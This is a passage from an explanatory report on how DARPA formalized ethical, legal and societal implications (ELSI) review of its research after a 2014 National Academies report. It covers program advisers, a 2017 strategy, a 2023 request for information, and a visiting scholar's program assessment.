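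The call was for research on using genomic information in medical care. The scientists would work out which patients might benefit and how to interpret their results. The ELSI researchers would study how to obtain informed consent, whether unexpected findings made patients anxious, and how clinics had to change their routines. NHGRI wanted the ELSI work to affect the science while the research was under way. Most of its earlier ELSI studies had either looked back at research already under way or finished, or speculated about matters that might not concern working scientists.

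McEwen told the committee that researchers had mostly reacted well, because many expected these issues to become more prominent as genomic medicine reached patients. But some teams with strong scientific proposals had trouble finding ELSI experts, even though NHGRI had supported the field for about 20 years. Military agencies could expect a worse shortage, since the National Science Foundation's ethics programs had received few proposals on military research. The committee suggested that agencies might have to pay to train specialists.

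The genome program therefore gave the committee a precedent and some practical lessons, but not the design of its recommended process. The committee cited the program's grants as one way for an agency to build outside expertise, but did not recommend a set-aside like Watson's. The screening and monitoring it recommended more closely resemble those of human-subjects review boards, which recheck approved research each year, and the idea of an accountable official came from corporate engineering.

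### Independent scholars or inside reviewers

Scholars with outside grants can plan long-term research and criticize the agency that pays them, but they may learn about a project too late to affect it. Internal reviewers learn about projects earlier but are less independent. An agency may also co-opt them by keeping the review but conducting it in a way that undermines its purpose. An employee who depends on program managers for cooperation might learn to flag only the problems that are easy to fix. The committee warned that outside advisers, too, may soften their criticism if they want the agency to keep them on.

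NHGRI's 2012 funding call was a partial solution, because it gave the ELSI researchers their own part of the project and access to the scientists. But they still had to join a scientific team to get funded, which could make them reluctant to question the project itself.

The committee based this comparison on the experience of some of its members, not on a study of results. It said that agencies could use both approaches together, which is sensible because internal reviewers could act on what independent scholars find. But its recommendations center on internal screening and review. Funding independent research is only one option among several, so an agency could follow every recommendation without funding any.

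### The charge of a "veneer," and outside reactions

The committee expected skeptics to say that separate ELSI methods for military research would push the hard questions aside while keeping up "a veneer of concern." It rejected this view. It said that there were real tensions between military missions and traditional ELSI concerns, and that nobody could eliminate them, but its advice might help agencies manage them better.

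This reply is more about the committee's intentions than about whether the process would work. Parts of the report support the skeptics, because an agency could use two pieces of its advice to manage critics without listening to them. The committee wrote that agencies must "maintain control" over how they take input from people who reject the premise that developing weapons can be ethical. It also recommended public engagement partly because consultation helps to "defuse" later complaints that officials ignored someone's views.

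However, the committee recommended that the process cover classified projects and allow for canceling research, which a purely cosmetic process would not need to do. Outsiders could best judge an agency's sincerity by how often its reviews changed or stopped a project. The committee asked agencies to keep that kind of record for their own use but did not ask them to publish it.

Outside reaction was mostly favorable, though much of it involved people who had worked on the report. An opinion piece published by InsideSources called the report "wordy and ponderous" but remarkable, and said that DARPA wanted to make ethics central to its research. The piece also described a two-day workshop at the University of Notre Dame on putting the recommendations into practice. DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker, attended, as did committee members and the study's director, Herbert Lin. The participants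 agreed that ethics was urgent in weapons research and that ethical problems were nearly impossible to forecast.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also held a public discussion of the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering report. The panelists were Lin and Robert Latiff, a retired general who had served on the committee. Jonathan Moreno, another committee member, moderated. The National Academies' *Media Coverage* lists articles in *Slate* in June 2014 and BuzzFeed News in March 2015. The *Slate* entry describes the report as suggesting a code of ethics for cyberwarfare, although the committee had recommended a review process, not a code.

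These responses show that the report got attention, including from a senior DARPA official, but they are not an independent test of its advice. The InsideSources claim that "DARPA has a plan" was also an overstatement, because the plan was the committee's and DARPA was free to ignore it.

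## What DARPA formalized after 2014, and when

After 2014, DARPA officials described an ELSI strategy, appointed outside advisers to individual programs, and hired a scholar to design an assessment for all new ones. Any of these might count as "formalizing" ELSI, because the word can mean at least four things:

- **A published principle:** the agency states how it intends to act, as DARPA did in 2010 when it promised to consider privacy throughout a program's life cycle, in Route Fifty's summary.
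- **Advisers attached to one program:** experts comment on that program only, as the Living Foundries committee did in synthetic biology.
- **A requirement in a call for proposals:** teams that want DARPA's money have to do ELSI work or explain how they will handle the issues.
- **A review that every program must pass:** the program manager cannot opt out.

Principles and advisers depend on the goodwill of the people running a program, while a requirement or a universal review also binds managers and performers who would rather not consider ELSI.

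### Advisers in individual programs

In 2013 DARPA began several neurotechnology programs, including research on brain implants that might restore lost functions or improve training. It required managers of its neuroscience programs to engage an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020). This was stricter than the Living Foundries arrangement because it covered a whole field of research. Managers had to hear the panel's advice, but not necessarily follow it. The Congressional Research Service's source was a presidential bioethics commission's report of May 2014. The finished National Academies book had come out only two months before that report, so the panels probably did not originate with the book's recommendations.

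DARPA used three other programs as examples in its podcast of May 16, 2024. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) says that medical, scientific, legal and ethics experts helped managers and performers find and reduce potential problems.

Safe Genes developed ways to control, counter and reverse genome editing. It covered gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow. A mistake could therefore affect people far from the laboratory who had never agreed to the research. The publications DARPA lists for the program include a standard introduction to gene drives for lay audiences, a classification of ways to engage communities, and two items labeled "codes." Other researchers can use these publications, but we can't tell from them whether the advisers changed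 any of the experiments.

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was meant to help forces in cities distinguish hostile people from everyone else. Such a system could mistake a frightened or confused civilian for an enemy. In the Moment, which was still running in May 2024, concerns decisions such as whom to treat first on a battlefield. Its researchers try to identify the attributes that make people trust a human decision maker, represent them in a computer, and measure how closely an algorithm matches them. Ethics is part of the technical problem because the researchers have to decide whose judgment the algorithm should match.

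DARPA's summary of the three programs does not identify any change an adviser made. The best account of such changes comes from Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who later became DARPA's first ELSI Visiting Scholar. She gave it in a July 2024 podcast interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), but did not name the program.

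Crootof had served on the program's ELSI working group. The group did not know that DARPA had planned an experiment with two tracks, only one of which would use the group's recommendations. But the performers regarded all the recommendations as good engineering and did not want to build a version without them, so DARPA abandoned the comparison. The performer that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all the technical targets and advance to the next phase. According to Crootof, the program stayed on schedule.

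This is good evidence that engineers found the advice useful, but much weaker evidence that the advice caused the winning team's success, because a strong team may have been better at both using advice and meeting targets. The abandoned experiment might have distinguished between the two explanations. The recommendations in the story also improved the technology. A recommendation that made a weapon safer for civilians but less effective would be a harder test, and Crootof gave no example of one.

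DARPA continued to use program advisers after her interview. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* reports that the agency chose seven organizations for ASIMOV, a program to measure how well autonomous weapons can handle ethically difficult situations, and planned an ELSI advisory group for it. In January 2025, ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* announced that Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales had won one of the contracts. The researchers study ethics as their technical task, while the advisory group separately considers what the program itself might do.

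None of these cases shows that DARPA put a requirement in a call for proposals like the one in the genome institute's 2012 call. DARPA's summary of Safe Genes, URSA and In the Moment describes expert advice, not a condition for funding. Individual calls may have contained such conditions, but the presence of advisers doesn't show that they did.

### The strategy DARPA described in 2018

DARPA also claimed to have an ELSI strategy that went beyond program advisers. According to DARPA officials cited in a November 2018 Congressional Research Service report, the agency had implemented a strategy, informed by the National Academies report, to address concerns as a program took shape and throughout its life. DARPA's director reviewed the strategy in the summer of 2017 with the agency's Biological Technologies Office and three outside ELSI experts. DARPA considered it effective, partly because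 of "positive feedback" from the ELSI community.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) repeated this passage in March 2020, but both versions rely on emails that DARPA sent in January 2018. The 2020 report is therefore not a second confirmation, and it does not show whether anything had changed since then. CRS also did not test the claim of effectiveness. It suggested that Congress might want to oversee how DARPA handles ELSI, and it still listed the subject as an issue for Congress in its August 2021 update.

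The emails suggest that DARPA had an agency strategy by mid-2017, when the director reviewed it. But the officials did not say that every program had to pass a particular review, who carried out the strategy, or what happened when someone raised a serious objection. The biology office's involvement might mean that the strategy was most developed there, where DARPA already had advisers. Favorable comments from ELSI experts are a poor measure of success because some of those experts may have worked with the agency.

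Outside experts still had serious objections to a DARPA program in October 2018. The program, Insect Allies, was developing insects that would carry plant viruses to crops and quickly change the plants' traits, to protect the food supply from disease, drought or attack. A group of scientists and lawyers argued in *Science* that others might see the program as an effort to develop biological weapons, which would violate the Biological Weapons Convention if true. They also thought that simplified versions of the technology could threaten almost any crop, and that the regulatory obstacles to using it on farms had been discussed too little.

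According to the Congressional Research Service, the program's manager replied that the work would end with demonstrations in secure greenhouses, that DARPA was not funding any open release, and that regulatory approval had been part of the plan from the start. This reply addressed the fear of an accidental release well, but it did less to address the critics' main worry, because greenhouses do not stop another country from copying a method. The dispute does not prove that DARPA's strategy had failed, since internal reviewers may have considered the weapons problem and decided that the benefits were worth the risk. If they did, their reasoning did not reassure these critics.

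### The request for information in 2023

On April 3, 2023, DARPA's chief of staff, Joseph Whited, gave a talk about the agency's commitment to build ELSI into research and development, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Ethics of Technology* (2023). The talk was the kind of statement of principle that the National Academies committee had asked senior leaders to make and repeat.

The next month, DARPA asked outside experts how to put ELSI into practice. Its notice, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), was dated May 12 and requested replies of up to four pages by June 9. The full request listed eight topics, including broad frameworks for judging risk, methods for building technology that meets ethical and legal standards, and practical definitions of "responsible oversight" and "equitable access." DARPA also asked whether existing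 ELSI processes would work in new technical fields, and what extra issues arise when civilians or people outside the United States use military technology.

DARPA said only that replies to the request would inform a possible workshop. It was not soliciting proposals, offered no money for replies, and did not require them from later bidders. The agency already had a recommended process from the National Academies and, by its own account, a strategy based on that advice. Yet it was still asking for comprehensive frameworks and for ways to apply them across its portfolio. The request reads more like the start of an agency-wide effort than the extension of a finished one, though DARPA may have wanted to update a working system for newer technologies.

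One reply, the Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023), proposed a different role for DARPA, which was to pay for protections that companies have little reason to fund, such as better security for language models. The think tank argued that private companies now do much of the leading work in fields like AI and biotechnology, so DARPA has less control over how those fields develop. It also suggested prizes run with other agencies, and help for companies in adopting existing safety tools. This advice could reduce harm from technology that DARPA did not create. But it treats ELSI mainly as a subject for DARPA to invest in, and DARPA could follow all of it without anyone questioning the agency's own programs.

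### The visiting scholar and the new assessment

While DARPA was collecting ideas, its *Visiting Scholar* announcement also advertised a one-year pilot position inside the agency for a mid-career expert on the ethics of emerging technology. Applications were due June 2, 2023. The scholar would advise on programs as they developed, do independent research, and have a chance to influence how DARPA organized its ELSI work. The post required a security clearance, without which the scholar could not examine classified programs.

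Crootof started around January 2024. She told Frazier and colleagues that she had considerable freedom to define the job, and that she was creating agency-wide policies and practices for thinking about side effects. The main one was an "ELSI assessment," a record of one or more conversations between a program team and an adviser while the program was still taking shape. It had four parts:

1. The adviser learns what problem the team wants to solve and how it plans to do so.
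2. They discuss issues likely to arise during the program itself, such as rules on animal research. A team developing a medical device might plan for the Food and Drug Administration's requirements from the beginning, instead of proving that the device works and then discovering that it cannot win approval.
3. They assume that the technology succeeds. They ask who would use it, whom it would affect, how an enemy might respond, and what new training or supplies it would need.
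4. The adviser makes recommendations. The team might consult DARPA's lawyers or privacy staff, organize a workshop with people the technology would affect, or change the program's measures of success.

Changing the measures of success could have large effects, because DARPA uses them to decide which work continues. In Crootof's example, a manager could make low cost one of the targets for a technology that would help many people, which would give performers a reason to design something more people could afford.

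This assessment comes earlier than the National Academies committee's screening of research proposals, because an agency has usually settled a program's goals before proposals arrive. Crootof's advisers could question the goals themselves, but they could not yet know the details of each team's experiments. The assessment would therefore miss some problems unless people kept looking for them later. Crootof agreed and wanted ELSI discussions "early and often." She said it would be a failure if managers filled in a worksheet and considered the matter closed.

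Crootof also addressed whether an assessment could lead DARPA not to start a program. Her interviewer raised a $78 million program for more efficient AI chips, which rival countries might see as part of an arms race. She told Frazier and colleagues that DARPA should compare the added benefits and risks of its work with what others are already doing, and also consider the consequences of not acting. This is a sensible way to estimate what difference one program makes, but it favors going ahead, because in a competitive field every participant can argue that others would do the work anyway.

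Crootof asked more of DARPA's staff than the agency had when it defended Total Information Awareness and its director described them as toolmakers. She accepted that DARPA does not control how people use the technology it develops, and she thought its staff should not be legally liable for that use. But she believed they had a moral responsibility to reduce foreseeable harm, for example by designing systems that record how a user made a decision.

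She counted whole programs as motivated by ELSI concerns, including ones to reduce waste or to stop hackers from making people sick through augmented reality headsets. One such program adds "speed bumps" to chatbot conversations so that people are less likely to accept the answers uncritically. These aims are worthwhile, but counting the programs as ELSI stretches the term. A program with a good purpose still needs an assessment, because it can reduce one harm and create others.

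### How widely DARPA used the assessment by mid-2024

In DARPA's podcast *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (April 30, 2024), an official was to discuss "what it would mean" to incorporate ELSI more formally across the agency. The page describes Crootof as developing a process. This wording suggests that DARPA did not yet consider the change complete, and it remains on the agency's current website in *Introducing ELSI* (2024). However, a podcast description is not a policy document, and the wording may not have been updated.

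The show notes for DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* also contain the agency's clearest acknowledgment of where the term came from. They link to a history by Dolan, Lee and Cho for the "origin of the term ELSI," and that history traces it to the genome program. The notes do not name the Human Genome Project, and they cite the article for the term's origin, not as a model for DARPA's own reviews.

In early July, Crootof reported more progress, telling Frazier and colleagues that every program in formation had an ELSI conversation. Later in the interview, she described the assessment as "becoming common across all programs" and said she was still working out where it fitted best in the different procedures of DARPA's six technical offices. The second description is more cautious and probably more accurate. Together they show that DARPA intended the assessment to be universal and was well on the way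 to making it so, but not that a manager would have faced any consequence for skipping it or that a program could fail it.

The agency's director, Stefanie Tompkins, also described ELSI as unfinished that month. "We are trying to flesh out the recipe," she said, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). Tompkins said the people who worked on DARPA's early computer network, a forerunner of the internet, had foreseen online games but not social media. She wanted programs to produce information for policymakers, who without it tend either to accept a technology as it is or to ban it. This gave ELSI a purpose beyond improving DARPA's own projects, but she gave few details of how it would work.

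Meanwhile, DARPA was recruiting Crootof's successor. The call for a 2025 scholar, also published as DARPA's *Visiting Scholar*, had a deadline of June 3, 2024. A year earlier, DARPA had written that "many" of its roughly 50 new programs a year included ELSI questions. It now wrote that "all" of them raised such considerations, which better justified assessing every program. The new scholar would also work with "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator," roles that the first call had not mentioned. One scholar would have had to assess about one new program a week, so DARPA needed these additional people to cover them all. Crootof had already trained outside experts to advise on particular programs.

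The evidence therefore supports 2024 as the year DARPA introduced an agency-wide assessment, but not as the year it made one mandatory. DARPA's public statements from that year do not include an order making the assessment mandatory or a date when it took effect. The process was also easy to change. Crootof expected the next scholar to keep what worked and scrap what did not, which she saw as a normal part of DARPA's culture of short appointments.

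### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Job advertisements suggest that DARPA developed a permanent ELSI staff. By April 2025, the contractor Strategic Analysis had advertised online for an adviser to DARPA's "ELSI Team" who would take assignments from a "Director for ELSI." The adviser would train DARPA staff, study how adversaries might misuse new technology, and conduct "ongoing reviews of projects for ELSI compliance." Another contractor, SPA, advertised for someone to organize ELSI activities and described the team as working across all of DARPA's technical offices.

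A team with a director would be more lasting than a visiting scholar. The word "compliance" also suggests that projects had some standard to meet. But contractors wrote these advertisements to attract applicants, and Strategic Analysis did not identify the standard. The adviser was listed as able to recommend ways of reducing risk, but not to stop a project. The advertisements are good evidence that DARPA was paying for ELSI support, but weak evidence that it had a binding review.

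DARPA does not appear to have publicly named a scholar for 2025 or 2026, and there is no clear public account of whether Crootof's assessment continued under the director who succeeded Tompkins. The work may have continued without public notice, since much of it concerned programs that DARPA had not yet announced and that Crootof could not discuss.

As of July 2026, DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, a page about how the agency runs its research, still had an ELSI section. In it, DARPA said that managers and performers consult potential users and the public while developing programs, "with support from our ELSI Visiting Scholar," but did not name the scholar or mention an assessment. DARPA also said on the page that "every program" begins by answering the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions about whether the program's risks are worth taking, but made no equally definite statement about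 ELSI.
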